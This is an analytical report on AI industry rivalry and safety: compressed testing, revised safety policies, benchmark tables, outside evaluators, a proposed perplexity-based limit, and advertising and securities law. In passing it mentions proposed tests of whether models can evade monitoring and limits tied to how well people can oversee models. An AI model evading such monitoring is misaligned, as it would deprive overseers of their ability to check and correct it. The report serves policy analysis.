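In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. One person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's developer conference, so OpenAI may have chosen the date with Google in mind.

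The Financial Times published a broader account in April 2025, based on information from eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3. The newspaper's sources linked the shorter testing time to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's revised safety framework, which relied more on automated tests, appeared shortly after these reports.

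Both sides could be right about the facts. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Suppose testers have the same chance each day of finding a particular danger, and take two months on average to find it. They would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it within six months, but only 11 per cent within a week. If automation made them ten times as fast, the chance within a week would rise to 69 per cent. Whether a short test is adequate depends on how much automation speeds up testing, and OpenAI gave no figure for that in its reply.

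Some safety documents also came late in 2025, or never:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental.
- OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April. It said the model was not at the frontier.
- xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card six weeks later. An adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous abilities before the launch.

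A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late, and none of the companies blamed competition. Hurry could explain the late documents, but so could indifference to a promise that nobody could enforce.

A California act in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it, so a late report is now a legal risk as well as an embarrassment. OpenAI has issued a separate governance document that explains how its practices fit that act and the EU's rules.

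Rivalry's effect on testing itself is less clear. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. It launched the model two days later. A few weeks before the announcement, the Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the report was right, OpenAI may have disbanded the team for reasons other than rivalry.

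Companies can also test less often for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic raised the maximum interval between its full risk assessments from three months' worth of improvements to six. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had made teams run frequent tests when they could have been developing better ones.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

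The companies' written policies link safety to competition more directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company tracks and prepares for dangerous abilities. When OpenAI introduced the April 2025 revision, it wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

OpenAI attached conditions to any adjustment: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revision singled out the clause.

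The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks. If a rival's model already helps criminals build a weapon, a second model that does the same adds less danger than the first. One careless release could therefore justify a weaker standard at the next company, and that company's release could justify a weaker standard elsewhere. The public announcement is a better protection because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI used the clause.

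Anthropic's policy had a similar exception from the start, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces its history. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required much less. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would also have to press the US government to act.

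With one exception, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped the promise in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry measures alone. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

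The policy now has an appendix on competitors. Its two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace or greatly speed up top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
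| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To match their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

No promise to delay applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations its promise does not cover. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are also the most dangerous.

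Anthropic's first promise applies only while it has clear evidence that it is well ahead. If a rival publicly claimed to be close to a similar model, Anthropic might no longer have that evidence, so even an exaggerated claim could release it from its duty to wait.

These policies are the best evidence that rivalry has affected safety work, because the companies give competition as a reason. But the policies show only that companies changed their promises, not that they cut existing safeguards. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had kept all its current protections and weakened only its commitment to add stronger ones later. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless developers went ahead.

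Competition was also not Anthropic's only reason. Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer call the risk low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Some of the strictest security measures were also beyond what any single company could achieve, and the research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard as not currently possible. A company without competitors would have faced the same difficulties, but pausing would have harmed it less.

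Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision, then warmed to it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also pointed out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

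### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company claims in its October 2026 stock market filing that it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic's safety policy in 2026 treated a dramatic speed-up of this kind as a threshold that calls for much stronger precautions, so the company regards the same development as both a commercial necessity and a serious danger.

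Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic had good reason to sound like an ordinary company when selling shares, and a legal reason to stress the threat from competitors, as nearly every company that goes public does. The filing is good evidence of what Anthropic thinks it must do to stay in business, but weaker evidence that rivalry has made its models less safe.

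### Safety as a selling point

Competition can also encourage safety. Anthropic hoped that its first safety policy would start a "race to the top", and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. By early 2026, 11 other companies had done so. Imitation probably explains part of this, but governments were also pressing for such policies. The British government asked leading developers to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to do so.

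A reputation for safety also helps to attract staff. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026, had joined Anthropic because of its reputation. According to The State of AI, Coxon thinks the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. Coxon spoke as an insider, but had worked there for less than a year.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two effects. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a company that fixes the problem gains business. But they don't notice when a model becomes slightly less likely to cause a rare disaster, and the victims may not be customers at all. Competition should therefore improve everyday reliability while leaving catastrophic risks neglected.

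Trout's evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a survey of what machine learning researchers wanted and doesn't show what competition had caused. Seventy per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question included everyday problems such as biased decisions as examples of safety research, which Trout takes as a sign that they were mainly worried about catastrophes. Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues for compulsory insurance.

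A simple race to release models does not explain some recent decisions. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general sale. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a US government institute test major new models before release, although no law required it. A year later they ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI added monitoring after the break-in, with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A company that cared only about speed would not have accepted that overhead, though after the break-in doing nothing would also have hurt OpenAI.

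AI companies may not hold back models for as long as they used to. OpenAI took nine months to release all of GPT-2 in 2019, when it had little competition. Anthropic took nine weeks to go from announcing Mythos Preview to putting a model of the same class on general sale. Rivalry could explain the difference, but Anthropic was also able to add safety filters, which OpenAI didn't have for GPT-2.

### Whether one company can slow down alone

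Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If it paused development to work on safety while others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would also fall behind, lose its ability to study the most advanced models and have less influence on other developers.

Suppose five similar companies each add two percentage points to the risk of a disaster, about ten in total. If one stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to eight. Anthropic's argument works only if its absence would make the other four more dangerous by more than two points in total, for example because they would lack its safety research or face less pressure to copy its safeguards. That may be true, but nobody has measured it, and a company has an obvious interest in believing the world is safer with it in the lead.

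Every company can also make the same argument. If all five believe they are the careful one, none will stop, and each will cite the other four as the reason. Williams and Freund add that a pause could have done some good even if rivals ignored it, because it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have moved governments to act. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has.

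OpenAI has shown that a limited pause is possible. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this set it back competitively. The setback was evidently manageable, since OpenAI still launched two leading models that autumn. But a serious danger may require a much longer pause than a company can sustain.

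### Proposals to slow down together

At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to judge when a model reaches a limit.

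Anthropic has its own plans, called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if other companies don't, but will do the rest only if the whole industry joins in.

These proposals support the claim that rivalry limits caution, since both companies say they would go more slowly if others did. But making such a proposal requires little of a company. OpenAI left open where the first limit would lie and what a developer would have to do to pass it, so its proposal doesn't yet oblige it to do anything. A company might also welcome a limit for competitive reasons, either to hold back the leader or to stop others from catching up. An agreement between two American companies also would not bind Google, Meta or the Chinese developers.

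The proposals make it easier to test whether the companies are sincere. If their competitors accept a limit and OpenAI or Anthropic still refuses it, competition was not the real obstacle.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of risk from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

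For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49, tying with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest of any risk. An expert who gave the five levels 5, 10, 33, 35 and 17 points, in that order, would have the same average.

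The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6 per cent if governments and companies carried on as before, with a margin of error from 12.0 to 21.6. With practical, affordable precautions, their estimate fell to 7 per cent. Their estimate for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about as much, but only to 12 per cent. The experts may think a race is easier to control than the technology, although Saeri and colleagues caution that their data can't show why some estimates fell more than others.

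In this study, a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is a much lower bar. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than most. In earlier research, specialists tended to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters did. When the experts could choose any three risks as their main concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

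The study can't show whether rivalry has made companies less careful. Its definition of competitive dynamics covered states as well as companies, and assumed that a race raises the risk of unsafe releases. The experts estimated how much harm such a race would do, and had no more evidence than anyone else about what would have happened without one.

### No industry without rivals

To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers would need to compare companies that face a lot of it with similar companies that face little, as studies of other industries have done. Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied more than 11,000 garages and other businesses that test vehicle emissions in New York State. Those with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, presumably because drivers could switch to a more lenient tester.

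Every frontier developer has had strong competitors since at least 2023. Over the same period, investment grew enormously, models improved, and companies learned to automate much of their testing. Each of these changes could have shortened the time between releases or the time spent on tests. Competition also attracts investment, investment speeds up research, and better models attract more competitors. A simple comparison of 2022 with 2026 therefore cannot separate the effect of competition from the effects of the other changes.

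The years before ChatGPT are a poor comparison for judging how rivalry affects release speed and safety work. Companies had fewer rivals then, but their models were also much weaker and had few users, so the companies had less to test. China is a poor comparison too, because its developers compete with one another and with American companies.

A better approach would be to compare launches by the same company. If rivalry shortens testing, the time between the end of training and release should be shorter when a competitor has just launched a strong model. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release, but companies rarely publish such dates now.

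## Outside evaluators, shared measures and advertising law

Companies seldom publish the records needed to judge whether a claim about a model is fair, so outsiders have to check it in other ways. They can test the model themselves, persuade every company to report the same measurement, or use the law against a company that misleads people.

### How evaluators test models

An outside evaluator runs many companies' models on the same tests and publishes all the results, including those a company would have left out of its own table. Artificial Analysis uses its own harness to run each model three times on every task in FrontierCode 2.0. Sixty per cent of Artificial Analysis's index now depends on tests with secret questions or answers, which are harder for a developer to train for.

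Even under common rules, the evaluator has to choose how much reasoning to pay for. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. The headline ranking mostly compares models at their highest settings, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting gets a much weaker product than the one ranked.

Epoch AI combines results from its own tests with other published results in its Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index's method, which comes from Ho and colleagues and can rate a model without results from every test. The estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the ranges for newer models are similar, GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in autumn 2026 was too small to show which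 model was better.

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. It runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. For example, a model that completes half of the four-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours.

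A four-hour time horizon means that the work would take a person about four hours, not that the model works alone for that long. In a passage quoted by Ftrain, Anthropic contrasted the time horizon of the older Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the length of turns in its coding product, which end when the model stops or a user interrupts it. All but one in a thousand turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a forum post from before GPT-5's release, adds that METR's longer tasks also tend to need more specialist knowledge, so the time horizon partly measures expertise.

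ARC Prize can run a model both in a neutral harness and with its maker's preferred settings, as it did with Astra. Comparing the two results is the most direct way to find out how much of a score comes from the settings.

All of these evaluators depend on access to the models. Artificial Analysis has said it tests models through accounts that don't carry its name, so that a company can't secretly give it a better version than customers get. This works only once a model is on sale. Before a launch, an evaluator sees what the company chooses to show it, and a company that dislikes the results can leave that evaluator out next time.

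### Gemini 4 in Google's table and elsewhere

Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced Google's new model on 30 September, when only selected users could try it. Google released it generally on 13 October with a table comparing it with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an automated audit by The Stochastic Parrot, counted 19 rows in the table, with Argon first in 13, tied in one and behind in five. Mashable counted 14 first places among 18 results and agreed about the five losses.

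Independent rankings gave a more mixed picture:

| Ranking | Basis | Argon's result |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, early October | Users' votes | First |
| Vals Index, mid-October | Finance, law, tax and coding | First with 68.9; Claude Sonnet 5.5 next with 67.0 |
| Intelligence Index, 30 September | Ten tests | 53, level with GPT-6 Astra |
| Intelligence Index, 27 October | Nine tests | 50, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI |

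Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google advertised the Vals result. The advertised result was accurate, but Google's comparison chart omitted Claude Sonnet 5.5, the closest competitor on that index.

Argon and Astra were tied on the Intelligence Index until October, when Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests. Argon's score fell by three points and Astra's rose by four, though neither model had changed. Scores on an index depend on which tests its designers choose and how they weight them.

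The detailed results are more useful than the rank. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that Argon answered 50 per cent of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 63 per cent for Astra. But when Argon didn't have the correct answer, it usually said so. It gave a wrong answer in 15 per cent of such cases, while Astra did so in 51 per cent of its own. A company that wants a model to look things up might prefer Argon despite its lower accuracy.

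Two evaluators can also publish very different scores for the same model under nearly the same benchmark name. Argon scored 78 per cent on Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench and 51.3 per cent on the version from the software company Zapier, which Google used in its November table. Argon led its rivals on both, so the ranking is more reliable here than the percentage.

On 28 October Google had an even better model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 points and first place on four of the nine tests. By 11 November, Google DeepMind had a new 17-row table in which Carbon came first in 14 rows and Argon in one. The top row was the Intelligence Index, where Carbon led by a point.

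Argon did much worse in the same table. It beat every rival model listed in only five of the 16 rows that included a score for it, and tied with one rival in another row. A month earlier, it had won 13 of 19. Google had changed the selection of tests, and some of the rival models may have been newer, so the difference doesn't prove that the October table was unfair.

Outside evaluators found what Google's October table hid and confirmed Carbon's lead when it emerged, but they had little time to influence customers. In *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'*, Constantin (2026) reported on 19 November that Google had replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in its Gemini app, 37 days after Argon's general release.

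### FrontierMath and the company that paid for it

An evaluator's independence also depends on who funds its tests. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program could check. The problems were unpublished, so a model could not have learned the answers from the web. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent.

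OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, a fact that became public only with that launch. It also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this, and Epoch later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them earlier. Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

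No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the promise. But a company could benefit from access to the problems without training on them, for example by using them to decide which version of a model to develop further. To detect any advantage, Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems. A much higher score on the other problems would be suspicious. But when a model scores 50 per cent on 50 problems, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so this check could miss a modest advantage.

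Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it solved about 10 per cent of 290 problems, or roughly 29. OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems, which may explain part of the difference between the scores. But even if all 29 were among those 180, o3 would have scored only about 16 per cent on that set.

OpenAI had also used more computing power and its own harness. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said that the released o3 was a different model. OpenAI's December chart included a lower result close to Epoch's, though the company promoted the higher one. Both measurements could therefore be correct. The outside test showed that buyers couldn't buy the performance OpenAI had advertised four months earlier.

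FrontierMath's problems also contained errors, which Epoch corrected in 2026. The revised Tier 4, the hardest part, seems to have 41 problems, down from 48. If all seven missing problems had wrong answers, a perfect model could have scored no more than about 85 per cent on the old set. Having experts write the problems and keeping the answers secret doesn't prevent such errors, and the secrecy makes them harder for outsiders to find.

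By September 2026 Tier 4 was saturated. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems (97.6 per cent), according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best model had scored about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. OpenAI had paid for Tier 4 as well, but its access to the problems can't explain most of this rise, because Claude Fable 5.1 scored 83 per cent in OpenAI's own table and there is no sign that Anthropic had seen them.

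The lasting damage from the funding was mainly to trust. An evaluator that takes a developer's money for a test can reduce the harm by announcing the payment before any results, publishing a written agreement on access, and keeping enough questions secret to detect whether the developer has an advantage.

### One number for every company

Tests like FrontierMath become saturated, and companies can choose which of them to report. A measure that every developer published in the same way would make it harder to leave out bad results. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested using perplexity as this measure.

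A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text, called a token, over and over again. This stage is pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, based on the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* gives the formula:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th. For a text of two tokens:

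- If model A gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4.
- If model B gives them 1/2 and 1/2, its perplexity is √(2 × 2) = 2.

Model A has a perplexity of 4, which means its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so model B, with a perplexity of 2, does better on this measure. Companies usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for A and 0.69 for B.

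In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from their ability to predict text. He proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it in shared safety standards, such as the limits in OpenAI's plan for a joint slowdown. Among older public models, average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as text prediction improved.

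Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer idea of the company's position. In *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Parekh (2026) reads Pachocki's chart as showing that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 for a model OpenAI hasn't released. A release announcement would not normally include that last figure. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such openness can increase the danger.

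### What perplexity misses

OpenAI's curve barely moved during much of the period when its models improved most visibly. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, differed little on the curve. Yet Epoch found that the best scores on its index rose nearly twice as fast from April 2024 as before.

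The missing progress came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, such as a correct proof or a working program. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic focused on this in his reply on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

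*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concluded that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one.

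He also considered the measure easy to game. Companies want their models to look good in launch tables, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models look slightly worse than they are. A company could stop pretraining just before the limit and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, so the limit could push companies towards a riskier way of improving their models.

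Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If leading companies followed the same pattern under such a limit, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov warns that the pattern may not hold for closed models, especially if a limit gave companies a new reason to improve the later stages of training.

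Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that OpenAI measured its models' loss on its internal source code. Anthropic also used its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Outsiders cannot repeat either measurement because the text and the pretrained models are private.

The way a company divides text into tokens also affects its model's average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900 longer ones, their average losses are 0.90 and 1.00. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it reflects no difference in ability. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct for this. An evaluator could solve the rest of the problem by measuring every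 company's pretrained model on a secret collection of new text, but the companies would have to give the evaluator access to those models.

Kaplan proposed combining a capability score for finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He was therefore open to shared measures, although Faisal's article ran under a headline that Anthropic thinks OpenAI's limit "won't work". He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. His alternative has a similar weakness, because Anthropic added private tests to Epoch AI's index to make its internal version, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's either. Without the auditors, Anthropic's preferred number would be no easier to check than OpenAI's.

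### Evidence for facts, freedom for boasts

American law already requires companies to have evidence for much of what they advertise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, the FTC has held that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a company cites a particular kind of proof in an advertisement, for example with the phrase "tests show", it must have at least that much proof.

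The rule does not cover puffery, meaning boasts so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on them as fact. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a federal appeals court decided that the slogan was puffery on its own but misleading when used next to specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut had not proved that the comparisons affected what customers bought.

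A benchmark score is clearly an objective claim, and "Welcome to the AGI era" is probably puffery. OpenAI's description of Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" falls in between. On a poster, it might be a harmless boast, but a court could read it as a summary of the table of test scores below it, in which Astra ranked fourth on the broadest measure of intelligence.

An accurate statement can also be deceptive if it leaves out something that matters to buyers. In principle, this covers a chart that compares one model's best of many attempts with another's single attempt. The FTC has long said that small print doesn't excuse a misleading headline. But it would have to show that the overall impression was likely to mislead customers and affect their decisions, and nobody has measured how launch tables affect buyers.

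### Cases about AI

Regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, have acted against several companies for exaggerating what their AI could do. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body, reviews advertising and recommends changes. It cannot fine companies, but if one refuses to cooperate, the division can refer it to the Federal Trade Commission.

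| Company and year | Claim | Who acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions, 2024 | They used AI to invest or give advice in ways they could not support | SEC | $400,000 in penalties between them |
| IntelliVision, 2025 | Its facial recognition was among the most accurate on the market and free of bias | FTC | Ban on unsupported claims |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | SEC | Order without a fine |
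| DoNotPay, 2025 | It was a "robot lawyer" that could replace a human one | FTC | $193,000 and a ban on unsupported claims |
| Workado, 2025 | Its program detected AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy | FTC | Ban on unsupported claims |
| Apple, 2025 | New AI features were "available now" | NAD | Apple agreed to follow the recommendations |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Its Copilot assistant made workers more productive | NAD | Microsoft agreed to follow the recommendations |

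The Workado case is the closest to a dispute over a benchmark. According to the FTC, the company built its detector on a model designed for academic writing, and an independent test on general text found it 53 per cent accurate, little better than chance. Even if the company had an honest score for one kind of text, it could have broken the law by advertising that score as applying to all kinds. A frontier developer that presents a mathematics competition result as proof of general intelligence overgeneralises in a similar way, though usually in vaguer words.

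The Microsoft decision is also relevant to launch claims. Microsoft had surveyed users who said that Copilot made them more productive. The NAD found that this was evidence of how users felt, but not of how much work they did, which is the advertising-law equivalent of a construct validity problem.

None of these cases concerned a benchmark score published by a frontier developer, and no American regulator appears to have ruled on one. The FTC began investigating OpenAI in 2023, but reports of the inquiry focused on personal data and false statements about people. In the cases involving Apple and Microsoft, by far the largest companies in the table, the NAD examined the availability of features and a productivity survey.

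The companies that regulators punished mostly had products that didn't do what the advertisements promised. Frontier developers' models usually do achieve the scores in the tables, under settings that the company discloses somewhere, so a case against them is harder to prove and less urgent. Legal action is also slow. The FTC announced its case against Workado in April 2025 and made the order final in August, which is quick for the agency, but Google replaced Argon in its app in little more than a month. The agency also isn't always keen to act. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order burdened innovation, although that case was about fake reviews.

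Companies can challenge a competitor's advertising without waiting for the FTC. They can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law, or file a complaint with the National Advertising Division (NAD). OpenAI and Anthropic would each have the expertise to find flaws in the benchmark tables the other publishes at launch, and a commercial reason to do it, but neither appears to have sued the other or filed a complaint over them. Each may fear having to defend its own tables, and complaining on social media is faster and cheaper.

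California has a more specific rule for statements about danger. The act that requires large developers to report on new frontier models also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. A company could break this rule by playing down a danger its own tests had found. The rule would not normally cover claims about coding scores.

### What a stock market listing changes

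The law bars companies from misleading investors even before they list their shares. In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping start-up, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million and told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, but according to the charges, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed nearly all of them by hand. The same law already applied to Anthropic and OpenAI when they raised private money.

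A stock market listing lets many more people sue. Private investors are few, can ask for internal data, and usually want to stay on good terms with the company. Since November 2026, anyone can own Anthropic's shares. Investors who lose money can sue together over a misleading public statement, including one in a release announcement. Because courts generally presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, investors don't each have to prove that they read the announcement. They must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, which investors suing over the registration statement don't have to do.

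With a daily share price, investors can also estimate their losses. Parekh gives Anthropic's market value as about $1.2 trillion in late November. If the company corrected an important score and its shares fell by 2 per cent, investors would have lost about $24 billion on paper. They would still have to show that the correction caused the fall, which is difficult when so much AI news comes out every week.

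The statement must also have been important to a reasonable investor. A half-point error on one of 20 benchmarks almost certainly wouldn't be, but claiming first place with a version that customers could never use might be, especially for a company that sells little except its models. Courts also dismiss securities cases over vague boasts, so going public could encourage companies to replace precise claims with vaguer ones. Executives can defend an optimistic forecast more easily than a false statement about an existing product.

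In June 2025 shareholders sued Apple, alleging that it had exaggerated how soon it could add advanced AI to its assistant, Siri. The case is an early test of how investors might use these rules. It concerns when a product would be ready, which is easier to check against internal records than whether a benchmark comparison was fair.

While OpenAI prepares its own listing, it must be careful not to promote its shares outside the official documents, although an exemption lets companies keep publishing ordinary product news for customers. Product news can be hard to separate from share promotion. The Financial Times, for example, saw Astra's launch as an attempt to retake the lead before the share sale.

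Meta had been publicly traded for almost 13 years when it advertised the Arena score of a version of Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download, so the threat of shareholder lawsuits doesn't reliably prevent such claims. But Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and few investors would have valued the company by that model's rank. Anthropic's investors have much more reason to care about its models' scores, and its lawyers have more reason to read the footnotes before a launch.
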